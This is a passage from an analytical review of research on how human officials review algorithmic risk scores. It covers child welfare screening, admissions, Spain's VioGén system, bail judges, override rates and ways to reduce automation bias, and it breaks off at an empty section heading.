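The paper reports restricting its analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer. However, its 516 cadet trials nearly match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which works out at about 519, so the restriction may not have been applied. Much of the measured aversion may therefore be people sensibly keeping a correct answer. That would undermine the paper's conclusion that participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

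### Child protection teams with and without a score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the most informative experiment, which studied real decisions about children by social workers in a large Colorado county. When somebody reports a concern to a hotline, a team of about five workers discusses it on the next weekday morning. They look up records and must agree whether to screen the child in, which means sending an investigator, or screen the child out. They investigate about 30% of reports. Many of the families they screen out never learn that anyone reported them.

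The teams received a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score. Managers encouraged but did not require them to consult the score, and training warned them against deciding on it alone.

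For 17 months from November 2020, a computer chose at random which households' scores the teams could see. The experiment covered 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of selective labels by using hospital records, which also cover children the agency never visits. They built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and drug exposure, and counted only visits made at least 30 days after the report.

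The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). A standard deviation measures how widely the children's results were spread. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21%, though this estimate on its own is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

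The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate, without investigating more families or more high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills found evidence of this among the children who were screened out, whose index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen the score. Since the computer had assigned households at random and nobody investigated these children, the difference implies that teams were better at recognising who was safe when they saw the score. This result is significant only at the 10% level, but other evidence supports it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the score, compared with 6% without it.

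### Why the workers and the score did better together

The score was based on different information from what the workers had. A child with no history could get a low score even though the new report clearly alleged sexual abuse and state law would require an investigation. If the new report did not describe abuse or neglect, a child with a long history could still get a high score. Both scores might be reasonable predictions from the past, but following either would be a mistake.

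The score could condense a long and messy history into one number, which seems to have let the teams focus more on the new report and on what had changed in the family. With the score available, discussion notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior". References to siblings and custody rose by a similar amount.

The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted 15 minutes or more, or the child had recently visited a hospital. That fits the explanation, because a summary of the history is most useful when there is a lot to think about. Still, a count of words is indirect evidence of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have led workers to consider the family's past.

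Workers' judgment mattered for children with the highest score, 20. When teams couldn't see the score, the children they screened out who had scored 20 went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was only 0.1. These teams still didn't investigate every child with a 20, but they were better at finding the ones who needed a visit.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had ignored the workers and investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have done just as well without a visit. Even then, workers who had the score got slightly better results than the algorithm under realistic assumptions, though the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that they did better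 than workers without the score is stronger than the evidence that they did better than the algorithm alone.

There are other reasons for caution. A simpler count of hospital visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100), and the researchers found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals to foster care. The trial is part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers helps to lead. Because nobody planted false scores, the trial could not measure what share of wrong scores the workers caught.

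More direct evidence comes from another child-welfare hotline, where a technical glitch caused the system to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, even though they did not know which ones were wrong. They must have been using other information about the case.

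### Two scores for the same applicant

Many public decisions have no single right answer to check a score against. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers in this situation. They built two models to help a selective American university sort applications. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but one had an extra year of training data. The two models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants on a scale of 1 to 10.

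A computer randomly chose which of the two scores the admissions officers saw. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when the higher one was shown. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

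The study rules out effects of more than about one percentage point. The university admitted only about 4% of the applicants in this group, so an extra point would still improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The result is good evidence that officers did not copy the score into their decisions, but it does not show that the score had no influence.

The effect also did not grow consistently with the gap between the models' scores, as it should have if officers had anchored on the score they saw. When the scores were three points apart, applicants were admitted more often if officers saw the higher one, whichever model it came from. When the gap was five points, they were admitted less often. (The paper appears to print some of these differences with the wrong sign, but the admission rates beside them are clear.) The groups with large gaps were small, so chance could explain much of this.

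Lee and colleagues cannot say whether the officers ignored the score or used it sensibly alongside essays and recommendation letters. The difference matters to an agency because officers who ignore a score will not pass on its errors, but the agency also gains nothing from it.

### What short tasks leave out

Most of the experiments that found strong automation bias used people with no casework experience. The tasks were short and fictional, and nobody's benefits or liberty depended on the answer. The West Point cadets could earn a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks. Caseworkers have to answer for their decisions, which may make them more careful, but they also get tired and have targets to meet. A 12-minute survey doesn't reproduce these conditions, so automation bias among caseworkers could be weaker or stronger than the experiments found.

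Short experiments also miss changes over time. Lee and colleagues describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there responded to risk scores but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less as the years passed.

Even a good field trial measures only how reviewers respond to one model at one setting. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this with simulated judges. The algorithm's measured effect on the judges' decisions shrank when a lower threshold made it recommend detention more often. Less accurate advice also led to an underestimate of how much the algorithm could influence them. These results depend on the paper's assumptions about how judges react, but they are a good reason for an agency to repeat its tests after changing a threshold.

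### When automation bias appears

The results conflict less when we consider what information the reviewers had. Sele and Chugunova's volunteers had little basis for recognising the worst recommendations, and the hiring and lending professionals may not have been able to detect a pattern of discrimination from single cases. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which was not among the model's inputs. For a benefits agency, this makes the contents of the file more important than the reviewer's job title. An officer who sees only the fields used to calculate the score has about as little basis for recognising a wrong one as the online volunteers had.

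What the agency tells people to do with the score also matters. The university presented its scores as a rough guide to where officers should focus their attention, and the Colorado workers could ignore theirs. Other systems turn the score into a default decision that stands unless the official overrides it. Lee and colleagues cite Alex Albright's study of such a system in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the default to impose harsher bail conditions if the defendant was Black. This resembles selective adherence. It also shows that a reviewer can override scores often and still make outcomes less fair.

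People made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. Someone who has seen a system get a hundred cases right has little reason to check the next one closely.

In the invented agency described earlier, four out of five flags are false, so officers who learn the outcomes are constantly reminded to doubt flags. About 99% of unflagged claims contain no error, but 1,000 do. If officers review unflagged claims as well, they are most likely to relax on those. None of the recent experiments described here measured how often reviewers miss errors in unflagged cases, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not detect such mistakes.

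## How often do officers overrule scores in practice?

Spanish police officers reportedly keep the computer's score in about 95% of domestic violence cases, while judges in an American trial departed from a risk tool's recommendation about 30% of the time. The override rate is the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer departs from the score. Officers should accept correct scores and reject wrong ones, but the override rate alone doesn't show how many scores were wrong. It is therefore a mistake to treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping or a high rate as proof of independent judgment, as people tend to do.

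### How VioGén scores a case

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police judge which women who report violence by a partner or former partner are likely to be attacked again. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reconstructs how the system works in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).

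When a woman files a complaint, an officer goes through 35 indicators and marks each as present or absent. The indicators include the use of weapons, threats that have worsened over the last six months, and suicidal thoughts in the aggressor. The software multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total puts the woman at one of five risk levels: negligible (officially "not appreciated"), low, medium, high or extreme. On an earlier version of the form, the scale ran from 0 to about 77 points, with low risk starting above 9.4 and extreme risk above 45.3. Each level has its own police measures, from follow-up calls at the bottom to round-the-clock surveillance at the top.

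The developers wanted those thresholds to place few women who would suffer another attack below the first one, and most grave cases in the higher levels. They also wanted the size of each group to match the resources available for protection, so a "low" rating depends partly on how many officers Spain has.

In VioGén, an officer can raise the risk level but cannot lower it, so overrides can correct only scores that are too low, whereas a benefits officer who clears a flag corrects one that is too high. VioGén officers also influence the score itself, because they decide whether each indicator is present. A worried officer could mark a doubtful indicator as present and get a higher level without recording an override.

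### Where the 95% comes from

The four sources for the 95% figure may all rely on one measurement. Eticas takes the figure from a 2014 text by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) credits an unnamed 2014 study. In 2024, officials gave the same number to the New York Times for an investigation that The Star republished. The Times's follow-up article, which ran in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents the figure as something the Times itself "found".

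Zurita Bayona had also written about VioGén a year earlier, in the Interior Ministry's journal. That article, *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), reports 1,164,787 risk assessments between July 2007 and March 2013 and breaks down the current cases by risk level, but its account of the system gives no override rate. AlgorithmWatch and the Times repeat the 95% figure without stating how many cases or which years it covers. The officials who confirmed it in 2024 may have had newer data, but an identical figure ten years later is more likely to be the old one.

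The age of the figure matters because the system has changed. In Eticas's own table, the share of active cases at the negligible level fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, and the share at medium risk doubled from 6% to 12%, although Eticas describes the distribution of scores as stable. In 2019 the ministry also added a second calculation, of homicide risk, which can automatically raise a woman's risk level. The system may now raise some cases that an officer would once have raised by hand.

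The audit is also inconsistent about what the 95% measures. In most places it is the share of cases in which officers kept the score, but at one point Eticas writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. These claims differ because, if officers change the score in 5% of cases, a few of them could be making nearly all the changes while the rest make none.

The figure is still plausible, and some research suggests that officers relied on the score even more as their workload grew during the pandemic. But the figure is a poor basis for precise conclusions about how Spanish police work today.

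### How often the scores were wrong

According to ministry figures reported by the Times, about 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, or about 0.03% of the 814,000 reported victims. The ministry would not release their scores, but the Times found scores for 98 murdered women in judicial reports from 2010 to 2022, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk.

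If we treat medium risk or above as a flag, VioGén flagged 43 of the 98, or 44%. That rate probably understates how well it identifies dangerous cases, because some women at the higher levels presumably survived thanks to police protection and so do not appear in a list of homicides. The ministry objects that some of the killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

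The scores do contain information about risk. Women scored at medium risk or above made up no more than 13% of active cases in any year from 2015 to 2021, yet they account for 44% of the deaths in the judicial reports, even though they received more police protection. A 2017 study by the system's developers, cited by AlgorithmWatch, measured the area under the curve at between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who is attacked again has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who is not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

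A later attack also does not prove that a score was wrong. If 14% of women rated low risk report further harm, the rating may still be accurate, because "low" may mean a 14% risk. The more important question is whether women facing that risk should go without patrols. An officer can raise an individual woman's risk level, but only the ministry can change the threshold.

The case of Lobna Hemid shows why an officer may have little reason to override a score. In January 2022 her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The police completed the questionnaire and accepted VioGén's low risk score. Seven weeks later he killed her. According to a police report, she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home, and her neighbours told the Times that the police had never interviewed them. The officer who reviewed the score had also supplied the answers used to calculate it, and had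 little other information to check it against. The child protection teams in Colorado, by contrast, had a new allegation that the model had not used.

Other officials may rely on a score that the police have accepted. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess her risk adequately.

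### The audit and the overhaul

Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit of VioGén, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then audited the system from outside, using public records of homicides and interviews arranged with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% knew their own score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas concluded from the 95% figure that the police were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

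The ministry objected that the audit relied on 31 interviews. This is a fair criticism of the percentages from the interviews, since 35% of 31 is 11 women, and women in touch with a survivors' group may differ from the hundreds of thousands in the system. Eticas is also careless with some of its numbers. Its summary says only 3% of women were at medium risk or above, but the table in its full report shows nearly 13% of active cases at those levels in 2021. The objection doesn't affect the 95% figure, which did not come from the interviews. The ministry has records of every score and every change, and could settle the matter by publishing an up-to-date override rate.

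In January 2025 the ministry overhauled the system. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out a new police protocol for the new version, VioGén 2. The software can no longer rate a woman's risk as negligible, the police must enter more information about her, and agencies can share information more easily. Most of the reported changes affect the score's inputs and labels, and relatively few affect how officers review it. But the changes make the 2014 figure even harder to apply. For example, officers can no longer override a score by moving a woman from negligible to low, because the negligible level no longer exists.

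### Basque, Catalan and Polish scores

The Basque police have their own questionnaire, the EPV-R. It has 20 questions, of which officers must ask at least 12, and a maximum score of 48, as a police inspector explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*. The police include the result as evidence in every report they send to a judge. A judge who assesses the man differently must then choose between the two assessments.

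In 2009, the psychologists who designed the original version of the tool published its error rates from a test on 1,081 men whom women had reported for violence. At the recommended threshold, the tool identified 48% of the 269 severe cases and wrongly labelled about 19% of the others as severe. A judge who always accepted a result below the threshold would have missed more than half of these severe cases. In a 2018 case, a Basque judge treated a man as high risk even though the tool had scored him as low risk. The man was stalking the woman and her daughter, which the questionnaire did not ask about.

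Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to assess the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to Euronews (2024), the data company Dribia recommended in a report that the Catalan government replace the tool with a system based on modern AI, or at least evaluate the current models. Until someone evaluates them, even a precise record of how often prison staff disagree with RisCanvi would be little help in judging whether they should have disagreed more often.

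For several years, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Such a low rate strongly suggests that clerks accepted the profiles out of habit or because of their workload. Someone would still have to reassess a sample of people, without seeing their profiles, to find out how many the computer had put in the wrong group.

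### Judges often disagree with the score

In courts, by contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that judges override risk tools frequently. *Man and Machine*, their review of research on these tools in bail, sentencing and parole, also finds that the tools have had modest effects at most and that there is no sign of over-reliance.

The first randomised trial of a risk-scoring tool in a working court tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to score people awaiting trial. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation about 70% of the time. In a sample of 1,891, their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no assessment. The result was similar across race and gender.

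The control group makes this trial much more informative than an override rate alone. A judge who agrees with a recommendation may have deferred to it or reached the same view independently, so 70 per cent agreement could reflect either. If the judges had been deferring on a large scale, their decisions should have differed from those of the control group, and the researchers would have had a good chance of seeing the effect on errors.

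Overriding the tool was often sensible. An analysis of the trial found that the tool's recommendations would have produced more misclassifications and more false positives than the judges did on their own, because it recommended cash bail too often.

Another study in the review examined what separates good overrides from bad ones among 62 judges. The judges who made better decisions than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a strong predictor of misconduct. Only the better judges had picked out useful information, though with so few judges this evidence is suggestive at best.

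The review does not show that Spanish police officers are equally independent. It is not exhaustive, and nearly all of its studies come from the United States. A judge hears from lawyers on both sides and can consider matters other than risk, such as the gravity of the offence. The American judges overrode a recommended decision, while a Spanish officer has to change the score itself, in the one direction allowed, after filling in the form that produced it.

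Frequent overriding can also do harm. In the Kentucky bail system that Albright studied, judges more often overrode the default to the disadvantage of Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted how judges departed from the tool's sentencing advice. These departures tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. An agency with such a record could still cite its high override rate as evidence that its officers think for themselves.

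### What a 5% override rate can mean

Suppose the officers in the invented benefits agency override 5% of its 5,000 flags. They clear 250 claims and cut or stop payments in the other 4,750. The model's precision is 20%, so 4,000 of the flags are false. Even if every override is right, the officers correct only 250 of the 4,000 false flags, or 6.25%, and cut or stop payments to 3,750 people who have done nothing wrong.

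If the model's precision is instead 95%, only 250 flags are false, and the same 250 overrides could correct all of them. But the override rate would still be 5% if officers cleared the wrong 250 claims.

| Where the 250 overrides fall | Precision 20% (4,000 false flags, 1,000 correct) | Precision 95% (250 false flags, 4,750 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| All on false flags | Corrects 6.25% of false flags | Corrects all false flags |
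| At random | Corrects 5% of false flags and loses 5% of correct ones | Corrects 5% of false flags and loses 5% of correct ones |
| All on correct flags | Corrects none and loses 25% of correct flags | Corrects none and loses 5.3% of correct flags |

The override rate combines two quantities that an auditor needs to separate. Let *f* be the share of flags that are false, *c* the share of false flags that officers clear, and *w* the share of correct flags that they wrongly clear. The override rate *r* is then:

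r = f × c + (1 − f) × w

Good officers have a high *c* and a low *w*. If an agency publishes only *r*, the other three values in the equation remain unknown. An outsider who also learns *f* can set a limit on how good the review could be, since *c* cannot be higher than *r* divided by *f*. With *r* at 5% and *f* at 80%, that limit is the 6.25% in the table. Perfect officers in this agency would override 80% of scores, which might alarm a manager who expected staff to accept most of them.

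For VioGén, the equivalent of a false flag is a level that is too low, because officers can only raise levels. They raised 5% of scores. If 2% of women received too low a level, officers could have caught all of those cases, but if 20% did, they caught a quarter at most. The reoffending and homicide figures show that some levels were too low, but not what share, so the 95% agreement rate cannot show whether Spanish officers are careless or mostly right to agree.

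After the glitch at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, De-Arteaga and colleagues could work out what the correct scores would have been and compare how staff had responded to right and wrong ones. Staff were more sceptical of the wrong scores. If the county had published only a single override rate for all calls, nobody could have distinguished these workers from others who rejected scores at random.

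## Which changes make officers' review better?

Reviewers catch more wrong advice if they have to think about a case before they see the advice. They also seem to do better when an explanation points them to evidence they can check. Most of the tests were online experiments with volunteers, so they are weak evidence of how much a benefits agency would gain. There is less evidence that training, written reasons and other common remedies help. Some remedies only change how often reviewers disagree with the computer, without making them better at knowing when to disagree.

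### More overrides or better ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate these two effects. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can tell an error from a correct output, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error. When an officer checks flags, a hit means clearing a false flag and a false alarm means clearing a correct one.

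Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

d′ is sensitivity, and the criterion measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting an error. Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The table applies these measures to the invented agency, which has 4,000 false flags and 1,000 correct ones.

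| Officers | Hits (false flags cleared) | False alarms (correct flags cleared) | Override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2,000 (50%) | 200 (20%) | 44% | 0.84 |
| More suspicious of every flag | 3,200 (80%) | 500 (50%) | 74% | 0.84 |
| Better at telling flags apart | 3,200 (80%) | 200 (20%) | 68% | 1.68 |

The suspicious officers are no better at telling false flags from correct ones than before. Their criterion has dropped from 0.42 to −0.42, so they clear more claims of both kinds, including 300 more that contain errors. But their share of correct decisions rises from 56% to 74%, because most flags in this agency are false. A manager who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that their judgment had improved.

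Langer and colleagues extend the method to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. An agency that wants to do this must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise nobody can say which outputs the officer should have caught.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

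Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 online participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to replace, with help from a simulated AI system that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Before seeing the suggestion, others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

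| | Advice shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging by the averages, people in the forcing groups probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%, so part of the improvement may have come from general suspicion of the AI. The three forcing steps had similar results, which suggests that pausing may help as much as committing to an answer.

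Committing to an answer also has a drawback, since people may then defend it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, evidence and confidence before they see an AI system's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first view. There is good reason to worry about entrenchment, because *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found in ten datasets that people whose own judgment conflicted with correct AI advice adopted the advice only 34% of the time.

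DWP goes further with Universal Credit advances by never showing officers the score. Benk and Miller's experiment gives this some support. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. An AI recommendation lowered people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before saying the theme was present, by 0.19. A recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed detectably between the groups. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as people with no AI.

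Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion. If fraud officers react the same way, a visible score could lead even experienced ones to accuse people on less evidence. Hiding the recommendation takes longer, however. Participants whose recommendation was hidden spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who simply received one.

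### Showing reasons or uncertainty with the score

Explanations are meant to help officers see when the computer's reasoning is wrong, but experiments from around 2021 found that explanations often led people to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. Later work has mostly confirmed this finding.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people reject wrong advice. People rejected 40.0% of it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accuracy rose because people agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. In the invented agency, where most flags are false, the same shift towards agreement would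 make decisions worse.

The experiment also tested a more detailed display, which showed one assessment based on the car's photographs and another on its specifications. When the two agreed, people rejected wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they could not see the separate assessments. But the researchers had set up the cases so that the advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed, and both assessments came from the same model. An agency that shows officers two warnings based on the same faulty tax record could mislead them in the same way.

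Explanations seem more useful when they make the evidence easier to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the Los Angeles court on debt cases in which the defendant had usually not responded. The files averaged about 55 pages. The researchers found that 4% of 188 cases decided for the debt collector had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

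One software assistant checks each legal requirement and highlights the relevant quotation or table in the original filing. Law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching. These figures combine cases where the assistant's recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't measure how many of its mistakes the students caught. The 66 students also had more time and resources than court staff do.

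A Stanford analysis described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. For the claimant with the payroll error, the explanation "high risk because of undeclared earnings" would probably make the officer more confident in a wrong flag. Links to the March tax record and the March bank statement would let the officer see that the two don't match.

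The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and these people did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite other studies in which people were better at telling right advice from wrong after learning how likely it was to be correct. Agencies could also show officers reasons why the computer might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that this has reduced over-reliance in earlier studies. An agency could do this cheaply by listing common causes of false flags, such as payroll errors, beside the score.

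### Written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Some agencies require officers to justify any override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists both requirements among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. They make overriding a score more work than accepting it, so a busy officer will tend to accept it. The requirements may prevent some careless overrides, but they also discourage good ones.

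Requiring reasons for both decisions would remove the imbalance. It could also improve sensitivity if officers had to cite a document, because they would have to open it first. This argument is plausible but doesn't come from an experiment, and officers could defeat the purpose by using stock phrases. An agency could test the rule by randomly assigning some teams to it and comparing their hits and false alarms with those of other teams.

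### A second officer

Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's judgment breaks the tie. The simulation recombined answers from existing experiments on subjects such as medical diagnosis, misinformation and rearrest. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person AI advice, and it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

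The improvement came from people accepting correct AI judgments more often, and the arrangement was worse at stopping wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person also rejected its answer only 47% of the time. People who received AI advice directly kept their own correct answer in 80% of such cases. The arrangement helped overall in the experiments because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it would be a poor fit for a queue of mostly false flags. It would also take a lot of staff time there, because a perfect first officer would disagree with 4,000 of the 5,000 flags and send them all to a colleague.

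The invented agency would do better to send the second officer the cases in which the first officer agrees with the flag. Officers like those in the table's first row would send on 2,800 claims. If the second officers were equally good and made independent mistakes, they would cut the number of people who wrongly lost money from 2,000 to 1,000, but would also wrongly clear another 160 correct flags. d′ would rise from 0.84 for one officer to about 1.03 for the two combined. The real gain would be smaller, because two officers who read the same incomplete file will often make the same mistake.

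### Training that includes wrong scores

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on reviewers being aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably not enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Having reviewers practice on wrong scores might work better, since people become complacent when they have only seen a system succeed.

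Benk and Miller's participants had ten practice rounds with feedback, and the AI was wrong in about 30% of cases. Sensitivity improved between practice and the test in every group, including the group with no AI, so exposure to the AI's mistakes cannot explain all of the improvement. People who received recommendations, with or without explanations, also lowered their criterion between practice and the test. Practice seems to have made them better at the task without protecting them from the recommendation's influence.

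Any benefit from training may also wear off. Spatola reports that in his own research, people who got used to receiving direct answers later missed even obvious errors. An agency would therefore need to keep testing its officers after the course, for instance by hiding test cases with known answers among their ordinary work (seeded cases). This would take staff time, as well as effort to build realistic files in which the score is wrong for the reasons that occur in practice.

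### Answering for accuracy, not speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed their flight experiment with one on accountability, published in 2000. Participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion in a review of research on government. Spatola argues that productivity targets and time pressure increase automation bias, because they make it rational for an officer to accept the computer's answer.

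An agency that wants to reward accuracy first has to know which decisions were right. DWP cannot learn this from its measure for the advances model, which counts a flag as correct whenever the officer refuses payment. The agency also has to count both kinds of error, refusing honest claims and clearing fraudulent ones. If officers get into trouble only for clearing claims that turn out to be fraudulent, they will clear fewer claims, including honest ones, without becoming more accurate.

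In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that fraud examiners in US federal agencies can be expected to rely too much on risk scores when they make decisions under pressure, and that pilots and audits should therefore examine how people use a tool as well as whether the model is accurate.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial and lending experiment with Yiling Chen, thinks such improvements do not address a larger problem. He examined 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". He believes most research shows that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise.

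Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human review makes a flawed system seem safe enough to adopt. The experiment by Sele and Chugunova fits this argument, since people chose the algorithm more often when they could correct it and then got worse results. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people accept AI more willingly when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks.

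Human oversight can also shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. He had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the companies that built the system responsible, because they chose to put it into use.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency would show that the algorithm is trustworthy, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that people can actually oversee the system. It would test people's ability to oversee the system in experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. The agency would continue monitoring oversight after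 launch.

The best reply to Green is that officers sometimes correct errors that the model cannot detect. Green mentions that call workers in Allegheny County were more sceptical of wrong scores, but gives this finding little weight compared with studies with contrary evidence. The later Colorado trial strengthens the reply, because teams that had both the score and the new allegation made better choices about which children to investigate. Even an improved model could not have used the allegation without being able to read it.

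Green also says that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without a significant number of overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This makes sense for a tool that recommends a decision, such as whether to detain a defendant, but less sense for one that selects cases to examine. Officers at the invented agency have to clear 80% of the model's flags, so the model would be harmful if they cut payments whenever it flagged a claim. But it finds errors ten times as often as random selection would, so it is useful if officers clear the false flags.

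These objections weaken Green's claim that oversight generally fails, but they support his demand for proof. The evidence from Allegheny and Colorado is persuasive because researchers measured what the workers did with the scores. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, likewise defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Agencies should be wary of Green's first stage of testing, though. Members of the public with no case file might fail at a task that experienced officers do well, so the agency could reject a useful system.

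Proving that human review works is also expensive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. An agency can save some of that cost by testing while it introduces the system, as the Colorado county did. Green would require proof only for high-stakes uses, which should include using a score that can lead to someone losing their benefits.

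## How many staff does human review take?

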